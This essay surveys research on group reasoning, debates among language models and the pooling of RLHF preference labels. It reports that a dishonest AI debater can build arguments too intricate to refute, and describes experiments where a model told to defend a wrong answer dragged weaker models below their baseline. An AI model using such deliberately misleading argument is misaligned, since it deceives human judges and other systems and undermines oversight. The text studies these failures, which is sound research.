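Members can check an argument only if somebody makes it. Psychologists study what happens when nobody does with a task called the hidden profile, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Suppose three people must choose between two job candidates. Candidate B has four strengths, and everyone knows all four. Candidate A has six, but each member knows a different two. Every member sees four strengths for B and two for A and so prefers B, although together they know enough to see that A is better. No way of combining their votes or their confidence can reveal this. They have to pool what they know, and the group can then choose A even though every member alone would have chosen B.

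Groups often fail at this because they spend most of their time discussing what everybody already knows. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), Córdova, Chiang and colleagues had 138 groups of three use a text chat to choose one of three candidates for a university post. Each person saw six ratings of each candidate, four that everyone saw and two that nobody else did. The correct candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's own information favoured a different candidate. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the correct candidate.

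Without help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the correct candidate, about what picking at random would give. On average, the 46 groups mentioned only 1.7 of the six private ratings for that candidate. The information was easy to understand, and every member could do the simple counting involved. In Laughlin and Ellis's terms, the group had enough information for a solution, but no single member had a correct solution to demonstrate.

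In the other groups, a language model that didn't know the candidates' ratings followed the chat and sometimes summarised it, encouraged quiet members to speak or argued against an early favourite. Groups with this help were right 56.5% of the time, whether the model wrote to everyone or to each member privately. Part of this gain may only reflect greater agreement, since a correct decision had to be unanimous and both kinds of help made unanimous votes much more common. Only messages to everyone significantly increased the number of private ratings mentioned, from 1.7 to 2.3. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports that teams of language models also have trouble with hidden profiles.

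### Checking and finding

Computer science has a precise version of the difference between finding an answer and recognising it. Finding a way through a large maze can take a long search, but anyone can check a marked path by following it. Similarly, whenever the answer to a yes-or-no problem in the class NP is yes, there is a short proof that a computer can check quickly, even though finding the proof may take impractically long.

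Fok (2023) uses this comparison in *In Search of Verifiability* to explain why people who take advice from AI systems often gain nothing from the system's explanations. Fok argues that an explanation helps only as far as it lets the person verify the answer, a property Fok equates with demonstrability. Fok classifies 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five of them the explanation made verification possible, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such a gain, and in those the advice and confidence scores had worked without any explanation. Because Fok both proposed the theory and decided which explanations allowed verification, this match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. But it fits the human experiments, where a list of considerations persuades less reliably than a proof.

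Marking a path through a maze proves that there is one, but proving that there is none takes more than showing one dead end. Questioning someone can sometimes settle a claim that has no short proof. Suppose a colour-blind person doubts that two balls differ in colour. They hide the balls, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, and ask a friend with normal sight whether they did. A friend who is bluffing would guess right half the time, and so would pass twenty tests in a row only about once in a million. If the friend passes all twenty, the colour-blind person can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though they still can't see the difference.

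This is an example of an interactive proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that a checker limited to fast computations can question a far more powerful but untrusted partner to verify the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Computer scientists believe that many of these problems are far too hard for the checker to solve alone.

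In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a related method, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In their idealised model, a judge who can check only one step of an argument can still reach the right verdict on the same large class of problems, because each debater can point the judge to a false step in the other's case. Some AI developers use a simpler method, showing labellers critiques of the outputs they judge.

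This works only if the honest side can find the false step. Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can sometimes build an argument so long and intricate that the opponent can't locate the error, despite knowing there is one. To the judge, this looks much like a sound argument that is too long to check. In the propose-and-check example, such arguments raise the rate at which members accept wrong proposals. If that rate rises from 10% to more than about 34%, the group becomes less accurate than its expert, and if it reaches 90%, the members' checking adds nothing.

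## How human teams and AI panels compare with their weakest and best members

Psychologists have often given a team's members intelligence tests and then measured how well the team performed. They summarize the team's ability by its members' lowest, average or highest score. Dennis Devine and Jennifer Philips pooled such studies in 2001 and found that team performance correlated at about 0.29 with the average score, 0.25 with the lowest and 0.21 with the highest.

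The lowest score is therefore not the best predictor, and it may predict performance only because teams with a high average usually have a high lowest score too. If teams of three formed at random from people whose scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest and highest scores would each have a correlation of 0.77 with the average. If performance then depended only on the average, its correlation with the lowest and highest scores would still be about 0.22 (0.77 × 0.29), close to both pooled figures.

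Later reviews broadly agree. Suzanne Bell's 2007 meta-analysis, *Deep-level composition variables as predictors of team performance*, found that a team's lowest and highest ability scores were both related to its performance in laboratory studies. Jiayin Qu's dissertation, *Deep-level team composition predicting team processes and effectiveness* (2024), reports the same for the lowest, average and highest scores. According to *Composition considerations for fluid teams*, meta-analyses have found that the spread of ability within a team is unrelated to its performance. This counts against the idea that weak members have a special influence. If the weakest member set the limit, a team with a wider spread should do worse than one with the same average and a narrower spread, because its weakest member is usually less able.

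The lowest score should matter most on conjunctive tasks, such as the roped climb, where everybody has to succeed. The pooled correlations mix many types of task, so they can't show whether this is true.

The student groups who judged photographs of eyes showed that a group's performance can depend on its weakest member without being capped at that member's level. Testing the weakest-member bound therefore requires comparing a team with its own members, or at least with similar people working alone.

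### The dispute over group intelligence

A correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in team performance. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues proposed that much of the rest comes from a general group intelligence. In two studies, they found that small groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation in scores in each study. This factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). They linked it instead to members' skill at reading other people, how evenly they took turns speaking and the proportion of women in the group.

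Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta replied in 2017 with three new samples. They also found a single factor, but concluded that it mostly reflected members' individual intelligence. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies with more than 1,300 groups and defended the original claim. In their data, how members worked together predicted the factor better than individual skill did.

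By late 2019, Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the group intelligence factor in every attempt, but independent researchers had wholly or partly failed each time they tried. *High-performing teams* found no significant link between group intelligence and turn-taking, skill at reading others or the proportion of women. Most studies in this field are too small to settle the matter, since on average they had only about a 60% chance of detecting a moderate correlation.

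The member with the weakest social skills may matter more to a group than the member with the strongest. Meslec and colleagues put their student groups' lowest, average and highest scores for reading mental states into one regression, and only the lowest score significantly predicted group intelligence. A member can be good at reading mental states without being good at the group's task.

Both sides of the dispute compare groups with other groups, so a group could rank high on general group intelligence and still do worse than its best member, or even its worst.

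### Twenty tasks compared

*The Task Space* reports an unusually broad comparison of groups with individuals. The researchers collected 102 tasks from published experiments, had online workers rate each task's features, and chose 20 varied ones. They recruited 1,231 people to work alone or in groups of three or six. Each task had an easy, a medium and a hard version.

Each participant worked either alone or in a group, so the researchers drew random sets of three or six people from those who had worked alone. They then compared the real groups' scores with the average and best scores in these sets.

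Groups beat a randomly chosen member of the set on 19 of the 20 tasks, and in 93% of the 120 combinations of task, difficulty and group size. They beat the best member on only 5 tasks, and in 26% of the combinations. Their performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60% better. Since the weakest member of a set can't score above the set's average, the groups also beat the weakest member in almost every combination.

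The comparison with the best member is stricter than it looks, because researchers identify that person after seeing the scores. Suppose three equally able people each answer 20 questions, with a 70% chance of getting each one right. On average, the highest of their three scores will be about 79%. A group that is right 75% of the time would look worse than its best member, although it is more accurate than any of them.

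Demonstrability, meaning how easily people can show that an answer is correct, best predicted a group's advantage, in line with the experiments on argument. Groups did well at unscrambling words and badly at moral reasoning. Although building words from a set of letters and writing advertisements both call for creativity, groups beat the best individual only at building words. Anyone can check whether a string of letters is a word, but groups writing advertisements spent time arguing about what was appealing.

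On one brainstorming task that asked for ways to sort foods into categories, groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. But three people working separately might have produced more by combining their lists.

The effect of difficulty also depended on the task. Groups' advantage over the average person grew on harder problems when they assigned students to rooms under various constraints, but shrank on harder rounds of Whac-a-Mole. A model trained on the features of 15 tasks predicted results on the other five much better than one based on a traditional list of task types, so the variation is not just noise.

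### A person working with an AI system

A person who takes advice from an AI system forms a group of two, usually with unequal members. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on such pairs. On average, the pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

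In one of the experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone. The AI system was right 73% of the time and the two together 69%, so people would have gained another four points by always accepting the system's answer. When the task was to identify bird species in photographs, the pair did better than either alone. People were right 81% of the time, the system 73% and the pair 90%.

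Across the experiments, human-AI pairs tended to do better than their better member when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI system. This is probably because the person makes the final decision, and people who are good at the task are also better at telling when to trust the AI's advice. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, when AI systems were much weaker. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, more pairs will be of the kind that did worse than their better member. Pairs also did relatively better at creating something, such as a text or an image, than at making decisions, but few of the experiments tested this.

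### How much a weaker model learns from a stronger one

In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) measured reception directly in panels of three language models. Each model first answers a question independently, then reads the others' full answers and revises its own. The models repeat the reading and revision three more times. Researchers call this debate, although the models don't have to take opposing sides.

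For each pair of models, Nilayam and colleagues ran several panels on the same questions. One had three copies of the first model, another had three copies of the second, and a third had two copies of the first and one of the second, here called the newcomer. They defined the gain as how much the two copies in the mixed panel improved after the first exchange, minus any improvement when three copies of the first model debated among themselves, to exclude what a model achieves merely by reconsidering.

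Take two copies of Qwen-7B, a small model from Alibaba, and add Google's Gemma-3-12B. On hard competition mathematics problems, Qwen is right 58.7% of the time alone and Gemma 67.8%. When a Qwen copy was wrong and Gemma was right, the copy became right after reading the other answers 62.2% of the time. That is Qwen's reception. The gain was 7.89 percentage points, and it was the balance of two effects:

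- In 16.5% of cases only Gemma was right at first. Qwen corrected itself in 62.2% of these, which added 10.24 points.
- In 7.5% of cases only Qwen was right at first. It gave up its right answer in 31.4% of these, which cost 2.35 points.

Nilayam and colleagues approximate the gain without this breakdown, from the newcomer's advantage (its accuracy alone minus the other model's) and reception. Their fitted line works out at roughly

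gain = 0.6 + 1.09 × advantage × reception

in percentage points, with the advantage counted as zero if the newcomer is the weaker model. Here the advantage is 67.8 − 58.7, or 9.1 points. Multiplying by 0.622 gives 5.7, and the line predicts a gain of 6.8, about a point too low.

The product of advantage and reception accounts for 99.5% of the variation in gain across nine pairs of models, compared with 77.6% for advantage alone. Nilayam and colleagues acknowledge that part of this fit is built into the measure. If the stronger model gets right everything that the weaker one does, the advantage is exactly the share of questions that only the stronger model gets right, and reception is the fraction of those that the weaker model goes on to correct. Their product is then the share of all questions that the weaker model corrects, which is nearly the gain itself.

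The role of reception in the fit also depends heavily on one pair, which answered only 100 questions. These two copies of Llama-1B, a very small model from Meta, gained only 5 points from a newcomer with an advantage of 23.3, because their reception was 17.9%. Without this pair, the advantage alone accounts for 99.3% of the variation, and including reception hardly improves the fit.

A better test used pairs that weren't included in fitting the line. Nilayam and colleagues kept the two Qwen copies and replaced Gemma with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that is right 80.2% of the time alone. The advantage rose to 21.5 points, while reception stayed almost the same, at 60.4%. If we use the reception measured with Gemma, the line predicts a gain of 15.1 points with GPT-OSS, and the actual gain was 16.9. So reception measured with one partner can predict the gain with another fairly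 well, at least for this model and this kind of problem.

Reception varied from 14.7% to 83.3% across the nine pairs. When the newcomer was wrong too, the other models corrected themselves only 2% to 14% of the time, so most of the effect came from the newcomer's answer. In the earlier experiments where people read a single written argument, nobody who started with the right answer gave it up, but language models often did. Two copies of Llama-8B, another Meta model, adopted a slightly stronger newcomer's correct answer 78.5% of the time when they were wrong, and abandoned their own correct answer 84.2% of the time when the newcomer was wrong.

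These two rates come from different questions, so comparing them isn't a pure test of the Llama copies' judgement. But they suggest that the copies deferred to the newcomer more than they checked its answers. The copies gained 3.6 points because the newcomer was right more often than they were, not because they could tell when it was right. The experiment doesn't separate copying an answer from following the reasoning behind it.

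High reception helps little when the newcomer is the weaker model. On 300 questions that required combining several facts, Nilayam and colleagues put two copies of Gemma with one of Qwen, which was 10.8 points less accurate. Gemma's reception was 62.5%, but it also switched away from some right answers, and its gain of 1.2 points could easily be chance. Still, adding Qwen did not pull Gemma down to Qwen's level.

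### Panels against their best member

Nilayam and colleagues compared the majority's answer with the members' own for five of the mixed panels. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The weaker model's figures are for its first answers alone, and the others come from the best round of debate. The stronger model debated copies of itself, except for Gemma-2B, which answered only once.

| Panel | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Majority of the panel | At least one member right |
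|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Llama-70B, one GPT-OSS-120B | 44.2 | 81.1 | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| Two GPT-4.1, one GPT-OSS-120B | 75.9 | 80.8 | 81.4 | 87.2 |
| Two GPT-4.1, one Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.9 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 87.2 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash, one GPT-4.1 | 75.9 | 81.6 | 82.7 | 87.4 |
| Two Llama-1B, one Gemma-2B | 37.7 | 61.0 | 48.0 | 71.0 |

All five majorities beat the weaker model, by 5 to 29 points. Three also beat the stronger model, but only by about a point. Picking the best round afterwards inflates the scores on both sides of the comparison.

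Nilayam and colleagues conclude that panels mostly pass on one capable member's knowledge, because in all five panels the majority's best accuracy was no higher than the newcomer's best accuracy in the same panel. But debate also raised the newcomer's accuracy. GPT-4.1 was right 75.9% of the time alone and 82.7% beside two copies of Gemini. Competence here means a member's accuracy when answering alone, and by that standard the three closely matched panels slightly exceeded their best member.

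The unequal panels did much worse than their strongest member. Two weak models that agree on a wrong answer outvote the strong one, and their arguments can also lead it to abandon right answers. Gemma-2B answered 61% of questions correctly before it read anything from the two Llama-1B models on its panel, and 49% after four rounds of discussion.

Panels also lost many of the correct answers their members started with. On 7% to 30% of all questions, at least one member answered correctly at first, but the majority was wrong after the last round of debate. On only 1% to 3% of questions, the majority ended up right although no member had been right at first.

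Nilayam and colleagues found that making copies of one model more varied did not make their majority answer more accurate. They gave three copies of Gemma-3-12B different instructions and different amounts of randomness. The share of problems for which at least one copy's first answer was right rose from 67.8% to 70.0%. But the majority answer was never right on more than 63.7% of problems, while three identical copies reached 67.9%.

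Any gain over the best member also has to justify the extra computation. In the nine pairs where the newcomer was the stronger model, a full debate used 41 to 87 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as asking that model once. The majority's best round beat the stronger model's first answer in only three of the nine pairs.

### When debate lowers accuracy

In a panel of identical copies, the weakest member is also the best, so any loss of accuracy puts the group below both. When three copies of Llama-70B read each other's answers, 8.8% of their right answers turned wrong and 3.0% of their wrong answers turned right, so their average accuracy fell from 44.2% to about 42%. Accuracy fell from 37.7% to about 35% for three copies of Llama-1B, but rose about two points for copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nilayam and colleagues counted missing or unreadable answers as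 wrong, so some of the losses may be failures to state an answer clearly.

Other researchers have also found that debate helps less than it appears to. In 2025 Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li reported that majority voting alone produces most of the gains usually credited to debate. In their theoretical model, debate leaves a member's expected accuracy unchanged unless members move towards right answers more readily than away from them. The same year Andrea Wynn and colleagues showed that debate among models of mixed ability can move correct members towards wrong answers. Hangfan Zhang and others compared several debate methods and found that they often performed worse than simpler methods, though mixing different models helped fairly reliably.

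A persuasive member who deliberately argues for a wrong answer can do more damage than a weak one. In a further set of panels, Nilayam and colleagues told GPT-OSS, which had joined two copies of Qwen, to defend a plausible wrong answer. By the last round, the two Qwen copies scored 6.2 points below three Qwen copies debating alone, whereas they had scored 21.4 points above that baseline when GPT-OSS argued honestly. Qwen was right 58.7% of the time when it answered alone, but only a little more than half the time after debating the misleading GPT-OSS.

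### Teams that fail to use their experts

Pappu and colleagues studied teams of four AI models with no fixed roles. The models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. The teams combined models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and answered 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Vote after discussion | Best single model | At least one member right |
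|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (exam questions) | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

Pappu and colleagues report that the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, but on these benchmarks they chose the best member separately for each question, as in the last column. A team could match that standard only by recognising the right answer every time some member had it. On four benchmarks, the team scored no more than two points below the single model that did best over the whole benchmark. Each had 100 questions, so differences that small could be chance. The team clearly did worse than its best single model only on MATH-500, where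 it was 10.5 points behind.

Discussion raised these teams' accuracy on all five benchmarks and doubled it on Humanity's Last Exam. This fits the finding that mixed panels improve when strong members pass answers to weaker ones.

In another condition, Pappu and colleagues told the team which member had the most expertise on each question. Accuracy rose to 83% on GPQA Diamond, 60% on SimpleQA, 36% on Humanity's Last Exam and 75% on MATH-500, above the best single model each time. No real team could rely on this hint, because it depended on knowing which models had answered correctly. The hint closed more than half of the gap to the last column on three benchmarks. This suggests that the main difficulty on those three was finding the expert, although Pappu and colleagues argue that it is making use of one.

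Their argument is stronger for the classic team exercises they borrowed from psychology. In one, the team has crash-landed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by how useful they are for survival. One model received NASA's reasoning about every item. The team's error was 79% larger than that model's when the other models weren't told which one was the expert, and 82% larger when they were. In a similar exercise about a fire on a yacht, the figures were 56% and 59%. Human teams, by contrast, usually match an expert once they know who it is.

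The transcripts suggest why. In one Moon discussion, the expert explained that the team didn't need a portable heater because their suits controlled temperature and they had landed on the sunlit side. Another member acknowledged this but proposed a compromise that moved the heater up the list. On the Moon task and one other, teams did worse the more their members proposed compromises, and better the more they deferred to the expert. The gap also widened as teams grew from two to four to eight members.

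When such a team compromises, its accuracy falls between those of its weakest and best members. Pappu and colleagues found that teams at least matched their members' average on both the exercises and the benchmarks, which normally puts them above their weakest member. Compromise also protected them from sabotage. When one member was given the worst possible ranking and told to argue for it, results hardly changed. The added GPT-OSS model did far more harm, perhaps because it was much more capable than the other members and was arguing about problems they often couldn't solve.

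The exercises used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, so newer models may compromise less. One exercise was a hidden profile, in which each member had important information that no other member had about one of four candidates for student president. Teams' error was 66% higher than the expert baseline, but only 17% higher when members knew who held which information, a gap that could be due to chance. In this exercise, finding the expert does seem to have been the main problem. The earlier research on language models and hidden profiles used 65 such tasks and found failures much like those of human groups.

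### When more agents stop helping

Capable models may gain less from working together. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams organised in different ways. An agent is a language model that plans and uses tools to carry out a task. They tested 260 combinations of task, organisation and model, and gave single agents the same instructions, tools and computing budget as the teams.

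The single agent's performance was the most reliable predictor of whether a team would help. When the single agent performed above a certain threshold, extra agents were unlikely to improve the result. This threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help or harm in 94% of new tests on two benchmarks of programming and command-line work.

Part of the reason is that an agent that is right 90% of the time can improve by only ten percentage points, while every extra exchange could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Kim and colleagues also found that how much errors grew in teams depended on the single agent's performance. They treat the threshold as a practical rule for choosing between a team and a single agent, not as a general law. Their full model explains only about 37% of the variation in team performance, so it is much more useful for choosing an arrangement than for predicting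 the size of the difference.

### Above the weakest, or above the best

Researchers use "best" for three standards: the most accurate member overall, the highest individual score picked after the fact, and the best answer to each question. The table shows which conclusions each comparison supports.

| Source | Compared with the weaker or average member | Compared with the best |
|---|---|---|
| *The Task Space* | Better than a random member on 19 of 20 tasks | Better than the highest score on 5 of 20 |
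| Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone | Better than the person alone | Worse than the better of person and AI, on average |
| Nilayam and colleagues | Better than the weaker model in all five mixed panels | About a point better than the stronger model alone in three, far worse in two |
| Pappu and colleagues | At least as good as the average member | Close to the most accurate model on four benchmarks, clearly worse on one, and below the best answer per question on all five |
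| Kim and colleagues | Not tested | Better than a single agent mainly when that agent performs poorly |

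## Pooling preference labels when labellers err independently

If one of two outputs really is better, and labellers judge alone and make independent errors, their preference labels are the kind of votes Condorcet studied, except that some comparisons are harder than others. A labeller who nearly always spots a large difference in quality may do little better than chance on a small one.

### Reliability in the Bradley–Terry model

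Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives every output a score r and makes the chance of preferring one output depend on the difference between the two scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a common extension that also gives each labeller a reliability β:

probability of preferring A to B = 1/(1 + e^(−β × (r_A − r_B)))

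If A scores 1 higher than B, labellers with β of 0.2, 1 and 3 prefer A 55%, 73% and 95% of the time, respectively. If a developer asks one of the three at random, the label is right 74% of the time. A majority vote of all three is right 86% of the time, which is far above the weakest labeller but below the best.

The log-odds of a correct label are β times the score difference, so the labellers' log-odds weights are in the ratio of their β values, however hard the comparison is. In this example, the best labeller has a weight of 3 and the other two have a combined weight of 1.2, so the best labeller should decide alone.

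By the jury theorem, equal votes also give the right answer on any one comparison, provided every β is positive and there are enough labels. But the scores are distorted if the developer ignores differences in reliability. The table shows the result when the three labellers contribute equally and the developer fits a single Bradley–Terry model with β set to 1.

| True score difference | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
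|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted score difference | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.56 | 1.87 |

The largest true difference is six times the smallest, but the largest fitted difference is only about three times the smallest. This matters because reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the differences as well as the order.

The distortion can put outputs in the wrong order if labellers never compare them directly. Suppose A is truly 3 points better than C, and comparing the two gives a fitted difference of 1.87. B is truly 2 points better than C, but labellers compare B with D, which is 1 point worse than B, and D with C, which is another point worse. The fitted differences for these two comparisons add up to 2.14, so B ends up with a higher score than A. This can't happen if labellers compare every pair equally often.

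Giving each labeller a single β is also a simplification. Liu and colleagues point out that the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and not on others. They review models in which β varies with context, and describe methods that use estimates of β to choose which labeller to ask about each comparison.

### Careless and hostile labellers

A labeller who clicks at random has a β of zero. Such labellers can't reverse the majority in the long run, but they greatly increase the number of labels needed to find it. When each label is right 74% of the time, the majority of about nine labels per comparison is right 95% of the time. If nine in ten labels are replaced with random ones, the same accuracy takes about 1,100. The number needed rises roughly with the square of the dilution, so diluting the useful labels tenfold multiplies it by more than a hundred. A labeller who always picks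 the first output does no more harm than one who clicks at random, provided the developer shuffles the order.

Labellers with a negative β prefer the worse output. They may be hostile or have misread the instructions. One labeller with a β of −3 exactly cancels one with a β of 3. If two labellers with a β of −3 join the three in the example, the pool still ranks outputs correctly when the difference between them is large, but it ranks them wrongly whenever the difference is below about 2.1. For those smaller differences, collecting more labels from the same people makes the wrong answer more certain.

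Some labellers may exaggerate to pull the pooled result towards their own view. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) design a payment system that makes honest reporting each labeller's best choice.

### Estimating competence without an answer key

To weight labellers, a developer has to know how accurate they are, but preference data don't include correct answers. If the labellers err independently, the developer can estimate each one's accuracy from how often the labellers agree with each other.

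Write x for a labeller's edge over chance, 2p − 1, where p is the labeller's competence. Two labellers with independent errors then agree with probability (1 + x₁x₂)/2. If every comparison had a score difference of 1, the labellers in the example would agree at these rates:

- the 55% and 73% labellers on 52.3% of comparisons;
- the 55% and 95% labellers on 54.5%;
- the 73% and 95% labellers on 70.9%.

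The agreement rates are enough to estimate the best labeller's competence without knowing any correct answers. Doubling each pair's rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of the pair's edges, which is 0.046, 0.090 and 0.418 for the three pairs. The best labeller's edge squared is 0.090 × 0.418/0.046, or about 0.82, so the edge is about 0.90 and the competence 95%.

The square root could also be negative, however. Three labellers who are right 5%, 27% and 45% of the time would agree at the same rates. The developer can't use agreement alone to distinguish a good pool from one that is wrong just as consistently, and so has to assume that labellers are mostly better than chance.

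With many labellers who each judge only some of the comparisons, the usual method is one that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It alternates between guessing the answers and rating the labellers:

1. Take a first guess at every answer, for example the majority label.
2. Rate each labeller by how often their labels match the guesses.
3. Guess the answers again, now giving more weight to labellers with better ratings. If the 95% labeller votes for A and the other two vote for B, the odds are about 6 to 1 in favour of A, although the majority chose B.
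4. Rate the labellers again, counting each label by the probability that it is right. A vote for A in this case counts as 0.86 of a correct label.
5. Repeat until the ratings stop changing.

Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before under the estimated ratings, though the process can settle on a solution that is not the best. The full version replaces each labeller's single rating with a table that gives the probability of each label for each true answer, so it can also describe someone who calls too many comparisons a tie.

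In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied this method to MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 labellers. The average reliability was 0.65 on a three-way choice between the first output, the second and a tie, and most labellers scored between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4, mostly because they had labelled too little for a stable estimate. Even with an answer key, an estimate based on 20 labels from someone who is right 73% of the time would have a standard error of 10 percentage points. Weighting labellers by badly wrong estimates can be worse than not weighting them at all, as it was in the group with one overrated member.

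*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes another way to rate labellers, which is to check whether they give the same answer when a comparison comes back later, in different words or with the outputs in a different order. Inconsistent labellers would then get less weight. This works even if nobody else has judged the same comparison. But a labeller who reliably prefers the worse output would also pass, so consistency doesn't establish competence.

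### From rating labellers to training models

According to *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), Xi Chen and others adapted Dawid and Skene's idea to pairwise comparisons in 2013. Their method, Crowd-BT, estimates item scores and labeller reliability together. *RE-PO* builds a similar alternation into language model training, using the model's own predictions to check every label.

Suppose a labeller with a reliability of 0.7 prefers A, and the model puts the probability that A is better at 80%. The probability that the label is right is then

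(0.8 × 0.7)/(0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.90

If the model gives that probability as only 20%, the figure falls to 0.37, and training pushes the model more towards B than A. The labeller's new reliability is the average of these probabilities over all the labels they gave. One label per comparison is enough because the model's prediction takes the place of a second label.

Cao and colleagues prove that the method finds each labeller's true reliability if the model's probabilities are already correct. They also tested it with a small model, treating the labels of OpenAI's GPT-4o as the truth and adding random errors. The estimates stayed close to the true reliabilities, including when only one of the two simulated labellers became steadily worse. But they acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence, and the alternation might then fail to remove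 the errors.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) extends the approach to unpaid labellers by estimating the reliability of chatbot users who choose between two answers to their own question.

### Weighted against equal pooling

Huang and colleagues compared models trained on equally weighted votes with models trained on labels inferred by Dawid and Skene's method. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, which they trained on MultiPref without a reward model. Each figure is the percentage of contests the trained model won against an older version of GPT-4 on two standard sets of prompts, judged by another AI model.

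| Labels used for training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Equal votes, without the comparisons labellers felt least sure of | 38.7 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| Answers inferred from estimated reliabilities | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| The same, with more weight where reliable labellers agree | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Estimating labellers' reliability added between 0.6 and 1.9 points. Some of this gain may come from dropping hard comparisons rather than from giving better labellers more weight. Ties made up 29% of the inferred answers, compared with 12% under equal votes, and the researchers left ties out of the training. On Arena-Hard, removing the comparisons that labellers felt least sure of did almost as well.

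Across two datasets, two models and three training methods, the full procedure scored higher than equal votes in 32 of 36 results, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its labellers, so Huang and colleagues treated all labels in the same position as one person's. Gains on HelpSteer2 are therefore weak evidence about the effect of weighting individual labellers.

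Cao and colleagues report larger gains on MultiPref. Their method raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 39.3% to 44.4%, and Mistral-7B's from 26.4% to 28.8%. However, it also produced gains of up to 7 points on other data without labeller identities, where it treated all labels as one person's. Much of its benefit therefore seems to come from allowing for errors in individual labels, which a developer can do without knowing which labellers are reliable.

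Both tests used an AI judge to rate the final model and did not measure the accuracy of the pooled labels. They suggest that weighting votes usually helps a little. This is plausible when most labellers are about equally good, because counting votes equally is then close to the best rule.

Graded answers give weighting methods more information to use. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, each on an 11-point scale. The researchers used the answers of up to 20 participants to predict how the other 19 had answered. One method averaged the answers and adjusted the result towards the usual pattern. The other was a neural network that could learn how each person's answers related to everyone else's.

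The network needed about 17 people to match an average over 18 when answers were reduced to yes or no. It needed about 10 on a five-point scale, 44% fewer than 18, and 54% fewer on the full scale. A graded answer carries information that depends on who gave it. For example, a −2 from someone who is harsh about everything may mean the same as a 0 from someone else. Reducing both answers to yes or no loses that information.

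Developers often ask labellers how much better one output is than another, then keep only which one they preferred. Kagrecha and colleagues describe several well-known RLHF projects that did this, including ones at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. When the researchers changed their test to predict such choices, the network needed 29% fewer people when they answered on a five-point scale and 36% fewer when they answered on an 11-point scale. Training the network takes extra labels, which would reduce the saving to about 20% in their example of 10,000 questions with 20 answers each.

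These savings may not carry over fully to preference labels with a correct answer. The network estimated the spread of opinion in a group, and its advantage came from learning how people tend to answer, which is not the same as how competent they are.

### Labels per comparison and agreement

Most of these methods need several people to label the same comparison, but Huang and colleagues say that very few public preference datasets provide more than one label per item, and that many don't identify the labellers. Kagrecha and colleagues collected their own data partly because popular preference datasets had too few people per question.

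With only one label per comparison, nobody can measure agreement directly, so the available figures are estimates. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis suggesting that 20–40% of the preference pairs in modern datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. If labels were wrong that often and errors were independent, two labellers would agree on 52–68% of comparisons, compared with 50% if they tossed coins.

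The MultiPref ratings suggest a similarly modest level. Two labellers who each had the average reliability of 0.65 on the three-way choice would give the same label about 48% of the time if their errors were independent and split equally between the two wrong answers. If they chose at random, they would agree 33% of the time.

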